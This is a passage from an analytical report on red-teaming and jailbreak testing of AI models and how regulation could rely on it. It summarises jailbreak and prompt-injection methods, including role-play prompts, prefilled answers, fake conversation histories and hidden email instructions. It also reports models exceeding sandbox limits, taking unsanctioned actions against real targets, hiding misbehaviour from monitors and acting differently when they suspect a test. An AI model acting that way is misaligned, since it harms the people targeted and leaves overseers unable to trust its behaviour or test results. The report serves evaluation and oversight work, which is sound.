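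An automated attacker can also earn a high score without finding a real weakness. Nasr and colleagues trained one against StruQ that learned to repeat a string many times. Models tend to echo repeated text, so its high score showed little about the defence. The researchers therefore advise looking at the attacks as well as the score.

### Hours, dollars and computing

Nasr and colleagues ignored how much effort an attack took because they wanted to know whether a determined attacker could break a defence at all. They argue that a defence should not be called secure if a cluster of ordinary chips can break it in a day. That standard is sensible for research claims, but every product would probably fail it. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found universal jailbreaks, which are reusable techniques that work across a range of harmful requests, in every system the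 institute had tested. Since every system seems to have one, it is more useful to ask how much work it takes to find.

AISI measures this work in hours of expert time. In its report, a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took about 40 times as long to find in one model as in another released six months earlier. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of AISI's staff, gives matching times, which rose from about 10 minutes to 7 hours. He also describes a model that took his team about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. He attributes the gains in resistance to the work companies put into preventing particular harms. More capable models were hardly more resistant, and capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation.

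FAR.AI, the safety nonprofit that Gleave leads, measures effort in dollars. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 building blocks of known jailbreaks, which combine in more than 100 million ways. In July 2026 they tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 expert-built ones on four models. They counted a combination as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five domains, such as chemical weapons or hacking.

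Random search found 63 universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 and 18 in Gemini 3.1 Pro, at a cost of about $58 and $278 each. The experts found many more using the same building blocks. Of their 500 combinations, 385 were universal on Grok and 231 on Gemini. Neither approach found any in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that finding one in those two models by this method, if one exists, would cost more than $14,000.

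This is a better way to compare companies, because all four models faced the same attacks under the same conditions. But FAR.AI left out every attack that adjusts to the model's answers. And even if 1,000 randomly drawn combinations all fail, as many as 0.3% of the 100 million combinations, or 300,000, could still work (at the usual 95% confidence).

Other testers have broken models that did well in FAR.AI's test. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in the older GPT-5.5, but Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's experts found one that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had given them. The safeguards may have changed between the two tests. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also mention a universal jailbreak for hacking in GPT-5.6 Sol.

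*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) proposes measuring an attack by the number of arithmetic operations the attacker's computers perform. Two models may both fail every time within a fixed number of attempts, and so have the same attack success rate, even though one takes ten times as much computing to break. Computing is easier to count than skill, but the count leaves out the work of the person who thought of the attack. It also depends on which model the attacker uses to develop the attack, since some attacks developed on one model work on another with a fraction of the computing.

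### Fixing the effort in a rule

A regulator could use such measures to require, for example, that a team of experts fail to find a universal jailbreak for biological weapons in 40 hours. An inspector could check the hours, which are somewhat related to the time an attacker would need. The rule wouldn't list the attacks, so a developer couldn't prepare for them one by one. But it would still have to name the harm, because the model Davies describes would have withstood attack for 5 hours or 10 minutes, depending on what the testers asked for.

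The word "experts" would cause problems. FAR.AI's results suggest that skill can substitute for a great many extra attempts, and a developer that picked its own testers would have a reason to pick slow ones. One remedy would be to have the same team also attack an older reference model and report how much longer the new one took. A slow team would probably be slow on both models, which is why AISI's 40-fold figure is useful. But jailbreaks for the reference model would eventually leak, and every new model would then look resistant by comparison.

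Leaks also make hours of searching a less reliable measure, because only the first attacker has to do the search. Someone who copies the jailbreak from a forum can use it within minutes, and FAR.AI found the building blocks of some of its successful attacks in about fifteen minutes with a search engine. A limit on hours would therefore need a separate rule for attacks that are already public, which a model should withstand from the start.

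FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards is an attempt at such a rule. Developers meet it by protecting their models against the known building blocks of attacks and their combinations, using defences already present in other developers' products. FAR.AI describes the standard as a minimum, and a regulator could reasonably adopt it as one. Like any published list, it can lead developers to defend only against the attacks it includes. FAR.AI tries to limit this by withholding some attacks and planning regular revisions.

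AI attackers make it even harder to justify a fixed number of testing hours. In February 2026, AISI introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* cites a benchmark on which AI models were more than 5,000 times as efficient as human operators on difficult tasks. If a regulator lets testers use such tools, a model that passed last year may fail this year without having changed. If the regulator forbids them, the test simulates attackers working by hand, which real attackers no longer need to do. Either way, the regulator would need to revise the number of hours regularly.

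A budget in dollars would work better, because testers could spend it on people, computing or both. It would still need to be defined carefully. FAR.AI's figure of $58, for example, excludes the cost of building its toolkit, which the attacker is assumed to have already. A workable rule might set a minimum budget, let independent testers choose their methods, and require a public account of what they spent and when they found each jailbreak. The timing matters because a jailbreak found in the first ten minutes is much more worrying than one found in the last hour of a month's work, and a simple count doesn't show the difference. Developers could already publish most of this information, and Anthropic published some of it for Claude Fable 5.1.

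## Why tests go out of date when models and training methods change

An unchanged red-team test can lose its value as models change. Developers may train the next model on the test's attacks, which improves the score without making the model resistant to other kinds of attack. The next model may accept images or operate a computer, giving attackers routes the old test does not cover. It may also be more capable, so each successful attack does more harm even if the success rate stays the same.

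### Training on human preferences

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes early work at Anthropic, from a time when testers mostly worried about chatbots producing offensive text. The researchers paid 324 crowdworkers to hold conversations with an AI assistant and get it to behave badly. At each turn, the worker saw two answers and picked the more harmful one. The workers produced 38,961 attacks.

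The assistants came in three sizes, from 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters, and in four types. The plain model had one sample conversation to imitate, and the prompted model had 14 samples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. In the third type, called rejection sampling, the prompted model wrote 16 answers and a separate scoring model picked the least harmful. The fourth type used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that a model of human preferences scores highly.

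Larger RLHF models were harder to attack than smaller ones, while size made little difference to the other three types of model. This pattern appeared in the automated harmlessness scores but not in the workers' ratings of how well their attacks had succeeded. Models that used rejection sampling were the hardest to attack overall, though the researchers thought they often stayed harmless by being evasive.

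Earlier tests fed such models a fixed set of prompts likely to draw out toxic text. Prompting a model with the 14 sample conversations had seemed to make it much safer on those tests, but against live attackers the prompted model did no better than the plain one. RLHF also brought a new weakness, because attackers could exploit the model's eagerness to help. When asked to enter "4chan mode", it would play the part and produce offensive text it otherwise avoided. Anthropic's staff found this role-play attack informally. The crowdworkers' 38,961 attacks don't include it, or any requests for malicious code, although the models had learned some Python. Anyone who reused those attacks on a later model would have missed both kinds of attack.

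### Training on known attacks

Ganguli and colleagues used the workers' choices to train the scoring model behind their safer assistants, so the attacks became training data almost at once. Public test sets can also be used for training. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) describes using HarmBench, a widely used collection of 400 harmful requests, to train Google's Gemma and Gemini models. The researchers disguised each request with role-play, extra text or a long list of innocent requests. They kept the cases in which a model refused the plain request but answered the disguised one, which gave them 830 to 1,330 training examples per model.

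The plain requests had already lost much of their value as a test, since these models refused them but still answered the disguised versions. After the training, HarmBench was no longer a fair test of the models, and the researchers measured their progress on other collections. Training on known attacks is a sensible way to make a model safer, but an outsider who later runs HarmBench on the finished model can't tell whether a good score reflects general resistance or familiarity with the test.

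Recent results fit this explanation without proving it. *AutoPI* (2026) reports that the stored attacks in AgentDojo, a public prompt-injection benchmark, succeed in 4.1% of scenarios on Anthropic's Haiku 5.5. Another team reported 30.7% for the older GPT-4o-mini, in a different setup. The study of 7,826 harmful aims, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), found that fixed disguises now almost never work on Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and that most of the remaining successes come from adaptive attacks.

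Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, compared old attacks with fresh ones. An automated search evolved new jailbreaks against each of four generations of Google's Gemma, keeping the best one for each combination of strategy, disguise and type of harm. Mitra then replayed each collection on the other generations. Fresh attacks succeeded 12.3–33.7% of the time and replayed ones 1.4–7.9%. Gemma 3 would have looked fairly safe if tested only with replayed attacks, which succeeded at most 6.7% of the time, but fresh attacks succeeded more often against it than against any other generation.

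Training on old attacks can't fully explain this gap, because attacks evolved on the newer generations also mostly failed on Gemma 1, which couldn't have been trained against attacks that didn't exist yet. Many jailbreaks seem to work only on the model on which they were developed.

Test organisers can slow the absorption of their prompts into training data by keeping them secret. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) has more than 24,000 test prompts per language, split between a public practice set and a private official one. The private set should stay useful for longer, though a developer that hosts its own model could still record the prompts as testers send them.

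### Reasoning before answering

Many recent models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and users or developers can often switch this on or off. A single attack success rate is therefore no longer enough to describe how well a model resists attack. In a test Anthropic reported when it launched Opus 4.5 in November 2025, an automated attacker had 200 attempts per scenario to hijack the model while it operated a computer. The attacker never succeeded with reasoning on, but succeeded in 28.6% of scenarios with it off.

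Reasoning does not always help, however. Anthropic reported that turning it on for Opus 4.6 raised the success rate of hidden instructions from 14.8% to 21.7% after 100 attempts in one outside test. The company did not see this effect in its other tests, and it couldn't investigate properly because the testers had kept the scenarios private to guard against absorption. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic reported that reasoning made attacks less successful in coding (7.03% of attempts, against 17.44% without it) but more successful in a web browser (31.5%, against 17.8%).

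Reasoning also gives attackers something new to imitate, and the outside test Anthropic used for Opus 4.5 included attacks with fake reasoning. Testers can also easily get the reasoning setting wrong. The security firm Gray Swan found that some of its runs labelled "without thinking" had used reasoning because the default in Anthropic's interface had changed. If a rule had told testers to use the default settings, they would have measured different things before and after that change.

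### Images and sound

Text-only attacks succeeded 33.7% of the time against Gemma 3, the first Gemma generation that could read images, compared with 19.0% against Gemma 2. Mitra suggests that adding vision may have disturbed the safety training, but can't rule out a change in training data or method. Three runs per model are also too few to establish statistical significance. Gemma 4 accepts images too and was the most resistant of the four models, so vision doesn't inevitably weaken a model. Still, a developer that relied on Gemma 2's text results would have underestimated Gemma 3's vulnerability to text attacks.

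A set of written prompts became an incomplete test once models accepted images and audio, because an attacker can put an instruction in a screenshot or speak it aloud. An average success rate can hide differences between the ways a model is used. In a September 2026 test of hidden instructions, Anthropic reported that attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 within 15 attempts in 1.0% of cases overall. The rate was 4.1% when the model worked from a computer screen, 0.3% in coding and zero when it used other tools.

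### Tools and long-running agents

To test a chatbot, red-teamers could make harmful requests and count refusals. In a prompt injection attack, the user makes no harmful request for the model to refuse. *INFUSE* (2026) tested 19 models against such attacks and found that 19.6% succeeded on average. Every model's explicit refusal rate was at most 1.0%, so counting refusals would show almost nothing about how well a model resists these attacks.

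An agent can also resist an attack and still fail its user. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the hidden instructions in only 8.4% of runs, but its score on the user's tasks fell from 75.0% to 52.6% under attack. Long tasks are also expensive to run, and a spending limit cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs short. Its attack success rate was 3.2%, but *INFUSE* warns against treating this as resistance.

Agents can also hide an attack from their users. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran a competition in which attackers usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and leave no sign of it in its final reply. In one scenario, a user asks for a summary of urgent emails. Hidden text in a marketing email makes the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

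In about 272,000 attempts, 464 participants found successful attacks on all 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each scenario gave the agent only one turn, so the test doesn't cover an attacker who manipulates an agent over several days. The organisers expect fixed benchmarks to go out of date quickly and plan to update theirs every quarter.

### Filters and other changes around the model

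Developers can make a product safer without retraining the model. When a version of Opus 4.5 worked in a web browser, attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone, 7.6% with Anthropic's old safeguards and 1.4% with its improved ones. Testing the model alone can also mislead people about which product is safer. In a later browser test, Anthropic found that attacks succeeded in 29.7% of attempts on Mythos 5 and 0.93% on Sonnet 5, but none succeeded on either with the company's strongest safeguards.

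Changes to the interface can also make tests out of date. Developers using earlier Claude models could write the beginning of an answer and have the model continue it, which was a common way to obtain forbidden content. Anthropic removed this feature for Opus 4.6, so a test of that method would now record no successful attacks. But attackers can still supply a false conversation history in which the model has already cooperated, which sometimes works.

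Filters can create new weaknesses. When a filter for hacking or biology stops a request to Fable 5.1, the older Opus 4.8 may answer instead. Anthropic included this fallback in its coding tests for the first time in September, and two earlier models looked much worse than in July. The rate for Opus 5 rose from 0.56% of attempts to 2.68%. Fable 5's rate was 9.70%, whereas Anthropic had reported 0.45% in July for Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model. Sonnet 5, which Anthropic does not list as having a fallback, stayed at about 0.3%.

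The fallback to Opus 4.8 is the most likely cause, because attackers had succeeded against that model in 7.03% of attempts. That is below Fable 5's rate, so something else may have contributed. If the fallback is the cause, a filter meant to stop users from hacking also made the agent easier for strangers to hijack. The effect did not appear in the separate test of hidden instructions, where Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 was about equally resistant whether or not the older model answered.

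### The same failure in a more capable model

A test result can stay the same while a newer model becomes more dangerous. Mythos 5 and its successor, Mythos 5.1, each refused all but 16 of a fixed set of 112 harmful computer tasks (85.71%). But Anthropic also measured how well versions of the two models with reduced safety training could run influence campaigns on simulated social media. The Mythos 5.1 version scored 29.5 out of 32 on a campaign to discourage voting, up from 24.0 for the Mythos 5 version, and 28.5 on a campaign to divide the public, up from 23.5.

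These campaigns were not among the 112 tasks, and the normal versions of both models refused to run them. The targets were simulated people, so the scores don't establish that Mythos 5.1 would persuade more real voters. Even so, under a rule based only on refusal rates, the two models would count as equally safe, although the newer one could probably do more with some of the tasks it accepted.

Anthropic made the capability test harder for Opus 5 in July, but by September the company thought Mythos 5.1 scored too close to the maximum for the test to measure much more.

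### Prompt injection across Claude generations

Anthropic's system cards are unusually detailed, so readers can follow one kind of attack across several models. VentureBeat compared three developers and found that only Anthropic reported success rates for different numbers of attempts, and with safeguards both on and off.

Opus 4.5 with reasoning on got its perfect score against Shade, an automated attacker built by Gray Swan. Because the test could no longer show improvement, Gray Swan supplied a stronger attacker for the next model. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that this attacker hijacked the same Opus 4.5 configuration in 78.6% of scenarios within 200 attempts, and Opus 4.6 at the same rate. Comparing only the launch figures would therefore wrongly suggest that security had fallen sharply between the two models.

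Anthropic avoided that confusion by testing both models against both attackers. With reasoning off, Opus 4.6 failed against the old attacker in 7.14% of scenarios, compared with 28.6% for the older model. With reasoning on, it did better than the older model against the stronger attacker's first attempt, but no better after 200 attempts. The new model therefore seems to resist quick attacks better, but persistent ones little better.

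The table separates changes in the model from changes in the test. "Hidden instructions" refers to a newer set of attacks that Gray Swan collected from competitions. Reasoning was turned on for all the results.

| Models | Test | First result | Second result | Main reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, tested twice | Computer use, 200 attempts | 0% (November 2025) | 78.6% (February 2026) | Stronger attacker |
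| Opus 4.5, then Opus 4.6 | Computer use, stronger attacker, one attempt | 28.0% | 17.8% | Different model |
| Opus 4.8, then Opus 5 | Hidden instructions, 15 attempts, July 2026 | 5.5% | 2.0% | Different model |
| Opus 5, tested twice | Hidden instructions, 15 attempts | 2.0% (July 2026) | 4.8% (September 2026) | New attacks and scenarios, with filters and fallback on |
| Opus 5, then Fable 5.1 | Hidden instructions, 15 attempts, September 2026 | 4.8% | 1.0% | Different model and filters |

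On the same September test, attackers' success rate was almost four-fifths lower against Fable 5.1 than against Opus 5. Comparing Opus 5's July result with Fable 5.1's September result would suggest that the rate had only halved. In the September coding test, however, attackers succeeded in 9.26% of attempts against Fable 5.1 and 2.68% against Opus 5, so it would be wrong to call the newer product safer in general.

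A test can change even when its name stays the same. When Opus 4.5 launched, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported an attack success rate of 63% after 100 attempts on Gray Swan's older benchmark. A few months later, Anthropic reported 16.5% for the same model and number of attempts. Gray Swan and Anthropic had corrected grading errors in the meantime, and the later figure covered only instructions hidden in outside material. The earlier figure probably included attacks typed by malicious users, which may explain most of the gap.

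Some of the improvement in Claude models is real. Gray Swan held a live competition in which people wrote new attacks without knowing which model they were attacking. Anthropic reported that 0.19% of these attacks succeeded against Sonnet 5, compared with 1.41% against its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6. Familiarity with old attacks can't easily explain that difference.

But such comparisons are hard to maintain. Models that take part in a competition tend to do worse on the resulting benchmark, because attackers tailored their prompts to those models. Anthropic therefore stopped reporting results for some older models, which let it add nine scenarios and 670 attacks. The newer comparison is fairer, but it leaves out some results that would have let readers compare the latest models with earlier ones.

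### What a lasting rule could contain

Anthropic published system cards for major models in June, July and September 2026. A formal international standard usually takes about three years to write. A committee that started when Opus 4.5 came out would finish near the end of 2028, but the computer-use test that Opus 4.5 passed perfectly lasted about three months. A standard that listed particular attacks would probably be out of date by the time it was published.

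Other parts of a test last longer. The threat model in which a stranger can write something that an agent will read applied to email assistants in 2025, and it still applies to agents that operate whole computers. Reporting requirements can also last. A rule could require developers to state how many attempts the attackers had, whether reasoning was on, which filters were running and which model actually answered. It could also require them to run the old model on the new test and the new model on the old one. Such a rule would take much less work than designing a test, and it would have prevented most of the misunderstandings above.

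A lasting rule would also need to specify which events require a developer to test again. CSET describes red-teaming as a snapshot and recommends repeating it regularly. A fixed schedule is easy to enforce, but a developer could add a dangerous tool the day after a test. Mitra argues that a change in architecture, such as adding image input, should trigger a full retest. Other obvious candidates are a new training run, new tools or permissions, and a change of filters or fallback model.

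Some triggers for retesting would have to come from outside the company. Opus 4.5 looked secure until Gray Swan improved its attacker, so a rule that required retests only when the product changed would have left the old score in place. A regulator could require retests after a powerful new attack method is published, but somebody would have to decide which methods qualify.

Too many triggers for retesting would also do harm. When Anthropic updated its browser filters in early 2026, the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.6 rose from 0.26% to 0.77% of scenarios, or from one to about three of 389, but the new filters raised 15 times fewer false alarms. If every adjustment like this required weeks of expert testing, developers would put off useful fixes. A quick automated check could be enough for small changes, with full red-teaming reserved for new models, inputs and tools.

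The argument that these things carry over is good, and regulators can require disclosure and retests before a perfect test exists. But the argument has limits, because threat models also go out of date. In 2022, the crowdworkers all played malicious users, so a rule based on their work might have ignored attacks on innocent users. Lawmakers could write duties to report and retest that last for years, but someone would still have to supply new attacks every few months.

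## Models that recognise when they are being tested

New attacks can keep a test difficult, but they don't help if the model behaves differently because it has recognised the test. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is or may be in a test, threatens the test's validity because the model's behaviour during the test may differ from its behaviour in use.

When a model suspects it is being tested, the result is misleading only if the suspicion changes what the model does. A model can suspect a test and not mention it, or mention it and carry on as it would have anyway. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) uses the term "evaluation invariance" for behaviour that stays the same whether or not the model suspects a test. Anthropic asks for this in its published principles for Claude. The model may point out that it seems to be in a test, but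 should act as if the consequences may be real.

When a model recognises a test, testers may also be unable to conclude much from the results. In January 2026, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, examined early versions of Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's system card, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo saw no egregious misbehaviour, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo didn't expect to learn much about its alignment (whether it reliably acts as intended) without substantial further experiments.

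### Measuring recognition

The easiest way to check whether a model recognises a test is to search what it writes for remarks about being tested. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, had four models act as research assistants inside an AI company, with opportunities to sabotage safety research. A language model scanned the transcripts for such remarks, and people reviewed the ones it flagged. With reasoning on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 36.3% of cases, and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 in 17.1%.

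Even this simple count depends on which remarks testers include. The testing software can rewind a conversation when the model remarks that it is in a test, and then try another route. Testers who count remarks on all routes will report a higher rate from the same transcripts than those who count only remarks on the last route.

A model that doesn't mention a test may still have noticed it. Souly and colleagues also asked the models directly to distinguish tests from records of real work. Opus 4.5 was slightly better at this than Sonnet 4.5 on some versions of the task, although it had mentioned tests less than half as often.

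The latest figures are much higher. In December 2026, AISI published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, based on its tests of unreleased models. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This doesn't show how often the model believed it was being tested, since the figure would also count cases where it raised the idea and dismissed it. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it, according to the same report. OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning once they knew a monitor was watching, which makes searching that reasoning less reliable.

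Anthropic also inspects its models' internal activity. It found that in about 29% of transcripts, Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, privately considered that it might be in a test. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used a more demanding measure, which cheema describes. An investigator reviews each transcript using tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model's awareness of a test was connected to something it chose to do. In an automated behaviour audit, 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

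The 43% figure is closer than the 96% figure to what a regulator would want to know, because it concerns the model's choices and not just its thoughts. But cheema objects that Anthropic's system card gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, awareness of being tested changed the model's behaviour. It could have made the model either more careful or less careful in those transcripts.

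### Experiments on recognition and behaviour

Researchers trained OpenAI's o3 not to scheme, meaning not to pursue aims it hides from its users. Longterm Wiki reports that after the training, covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%, while awareness of being tested rose from 2.3% to 4.5%. The training may have made the model more honest, or better at recognising the tests.

If both rates come from the same runs, the test awareness that o3 put into words can explain at most 4.5 points of the 12.6-percentage-point fall in covert actions. That maximum assumes that every run in which the trained model mentioned a test would otherwise have contained a covert action. The rest of the fall must come from better conduct or from awareness that the model didn't voice, and these figures can't separate the two.

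A talk published by FAR.AI, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, describes a more direct experiment. When researchers removed a model's reasoning about being tested from its transcripts, covert behaviour increased. It decreased when they inserted such reasoning, copied from other transcripts, into transcripts that had none. Because they changed the reasoning directly, this is better evidence that it affects behaviour than a comparison before and after training. The effect was clear but partial. The speaker suggests that the model may weigh many considerations at once, or that some unspoken awareness may remain after the words are deleted.

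In other cases, a model misbehaves while believing that it is in a test. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs of the AISI hacking test in which it attacked real targets, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, ran the model in simulated copies of that test. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people, so its belief in a simulation can't fully explain the attacks. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

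A model's awareness that it is being tested suppresses bad behaviour in some tests and accompanies it in others, so evaluators cannot correct for awareness by adjusting every score by the same amount.

### The fall from 39% to 3.1%

Anthropic's sandbox results from November 2026 show how hard it is to interpret an improvement. The company tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counted the scenarios in which they used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and the older Mythos 5 in 39%, as Pogorelec reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). But Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict.

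Better behaviour probably explains a good part of the fall. Even if Mythos 5.2 behaved perfectly whenever it acted on a suspicion of being tested, and otherwise exactly like Mythos 5, it would have to act on that suspicion in about 92% of scenarios to bring the sandbox rate down from 39% to 3.1%. In Anthropic's audit, awareness of being tested affected a choice in 43% of transcripts. At that level, the rate would have fallen only to about 22%.

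An obvious weakness of this calculation is that the audit and the sandbox test are different tests. A sandbox with credentials within reach may look much more suspicious than an average audit scenario, and AISI's 96% shows how high suspicion can go. The comparison with Opus 5.5 helps a little, because that model scored lower for awareness in the audit but had almost the same sandbox rate, so the extra awareness of Mythos 5.2 doesn't seem to have lowered its rate much. Still, both models may have recognised this sandbox. The audit scores that cheema quotes also leave out Mythos 5, so they don't show how much awareness changed between the two Mythos models.

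According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagree on whether newer models behaved better because their training had improved or because they recognised they were being tested.

Anthropic could largely settle this by rerunning the scenarios while suppressing the internal activity that accompanies awareness of a test. If the rate stayed near 3%, the model would probably have become better behaved, and if it climbed back towards 39%, recognition would be the likelier explanation. The researchers would also need a control run in which they suppressed unrelated activity by the same amount, because any such interference might make a model misbehave. Anthropic has already studied suppressing unspoken awareness in an earlier Mythos model, as Yalvaçer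 notes in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*. A simpler check would be to make the sandbox look more and more like a real workplace and see whether the rate rises.

In its December tests, AISI had models try to break out of simulated sandboxes without alerting a monitor that could see only their actions. The version of Mythos 5.2 it tested, which had its safeguards off, refused in 64% of runs. When it did try, it escaped the weakest sandbox undetected 45% of the time, 凤凰网科技 reports. The 45% measures how well the model can escape when told to, so it doesn't contradict Anthropic's 3.1%, which concerns how readily the model oversteps its limits.

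### Which red-team results are most exposed

Tests of a model's own conduct are the most vulnerable to evaluation awareness. A model tested for sabotage, deception or attempts to leave a sandbox may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

Tests of whether an outsider can extract harmful help are the least affected by a model recognising that it is being tested. If a tester gets working attack code out of a model, the code works whether or not the model recognised the test. A criminal could send the same prompt, and could even claim to be running a test. Filters that run as separate programs don't depend on what the model recognises.

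A refusal during testing is weaker evidence of how a model will behave in use than a successful extraction. A model might refuse a request because it looks like a benchmark question, then answer it when a customer asks in ordinary wording. Red-teamers reduce this problem by repeatedly rewording their requests. Capability elicitation is somewhat more vulnerable to it, because a model that recognises a test of dangerous skills could underperform on purpose.

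In all these tests, a bad result is more trustworthy than a good one. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat undesired behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. Regulators could fairly easily write this into a rule, which would stop a developer from dismissing a failure on the ground that its model had treated the situation as simulated, as Anthropic at first partly did with the incidents it disclosed in July.

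### Making tests realistic

A clean result is harder to trust when a model can recognise the test, and the most direct remedy is to make tests look like ordinary use. Souly and colleagues built a testing environment that copied how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, handles tools and requests. The best model could tell ordinary tasks in this environment from records of real work only 62% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

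The sabotage scenarios remained recognisable even there, because few users ask a model to help retrain the model that will replace it. Souly and colleagues argue that this matters less if the same tasks occur in real use, since the model would be suspicious there too, but many of the most dangerous tasks don't yet occur in real use. They found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models, and warn that a model might commit it only when highly confident of escaping detection. Rewriting the scenarios may not help much. Longterm Wiki cites work by Ivanov in which the estimated probability that a scenario was a test fell only from 0.90–0.98 to 0.80–0.90 after rewriting.

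A rule requiring "realistic" tests would be too vague to enforce. A regulator could instead require that the model do no better than chance at telling tests from real customer records. But testers would need access to those private records, and a developer could train its model to give wrong answers when asked which is which. Realism also conflicts with containment, because a missing internet connection is a clue that the model is being tested.

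Very realistic tests have another cost. If models learn that convincing situations are often tests, they may treat real ones as tests too.

### Records from deployment and model internals

Examining records of real use avoids the need to simulate it. OpenAI monitors its models during training and internal use, in addition to running fixed tests and using AI agents to look for misbehaviour, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Before release, however, the only real use to examine is internal, and records may reveal a harm only after it has happened.

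Searching records also takes a lot of work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 481 million transcripts, mostly from tests and training, after which Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan had flagged. Few regulators could repeat that from outside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) proposes placing outside evaluators within the developer, with the same access as employees. It would be easier for a law to require developers to keep logs and admit evaluators than to define what makes a test realistic, but the law would have to protect users' privacy and trade secrets. It would also not fully solve the problem, since an agent that knows its work is monitored may still behave differently.

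Inspecting a model's internals can reveal awareness that the model doesn't put into words, but outsiders can do this only if the developer gives them access. Apollo Research (2026) argues for such access because it expects more capable models to be better at concealing that they have recognised a test. The methods are still immature, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. A rule that named a particular technique could soon be out of date.

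A rule limiting how often a model may mention being tested would be worse than no rule. *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Anthropic accidentally trained against the written reasoning of two models, and suggests this may have taught them to write reasoning that looks good to a monitor. A limit would give developers a reason to train against written reasoning deliberately.

A reporting duty would be safer. Regulators could require developers to explain how they measured a model's awareness of being tested, report results separately for runs with and without signs of that awareness, and show how the model's behaviour changed when they suppressed it. Developers could use whatever technique was best at the time. A regulator would still have to decide how large a change in behaviour makes a clean result unacceptable as evidence.

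## Judging responses and calculating attack success rates

A red-team test can produce thousands of responses, but most readers see only a percentage. To calculate it, testers must decide which responses count as successful attacks and how to count repeated attempts at the same goal. These decisions can change the result substantially, even if the model behaves in the test exactly as it would in use.

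### What the percentage estimates

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Microsoft researchers Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that red-teaming studies often compare attack success rates that measure different things. They draw an analogy with a medical trial in which 65% of patients survive on a new treatment and 40% on the standard one. Doctors would use those figures to estimate how future patients will do. But if 65% were the two-year survival rate and 40% the three-year rate, nobody could conclude that the new treatment was better, however large the trial.

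The attack success rate from a red-team test estimates the probability that an attack on the system succeeds. That probability has no definite value until someone specifies which responses count as successes, what attackers ask for and how often, and what access, information and resources they have. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, two rates support a claim about which system is safer only if it makes sense to compare the underlying probabilities and each test measures its own probability accurately.

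Testers can agree on how to apply a precise criterion even if it measures safety poorly. Many studies, for example, treat any refusal as safe, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Developers can guard against this by also measuring how often a model refuses harmless requests on sensitive subjects. Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.1 refused 0.34% of such requests in the company's chat app.

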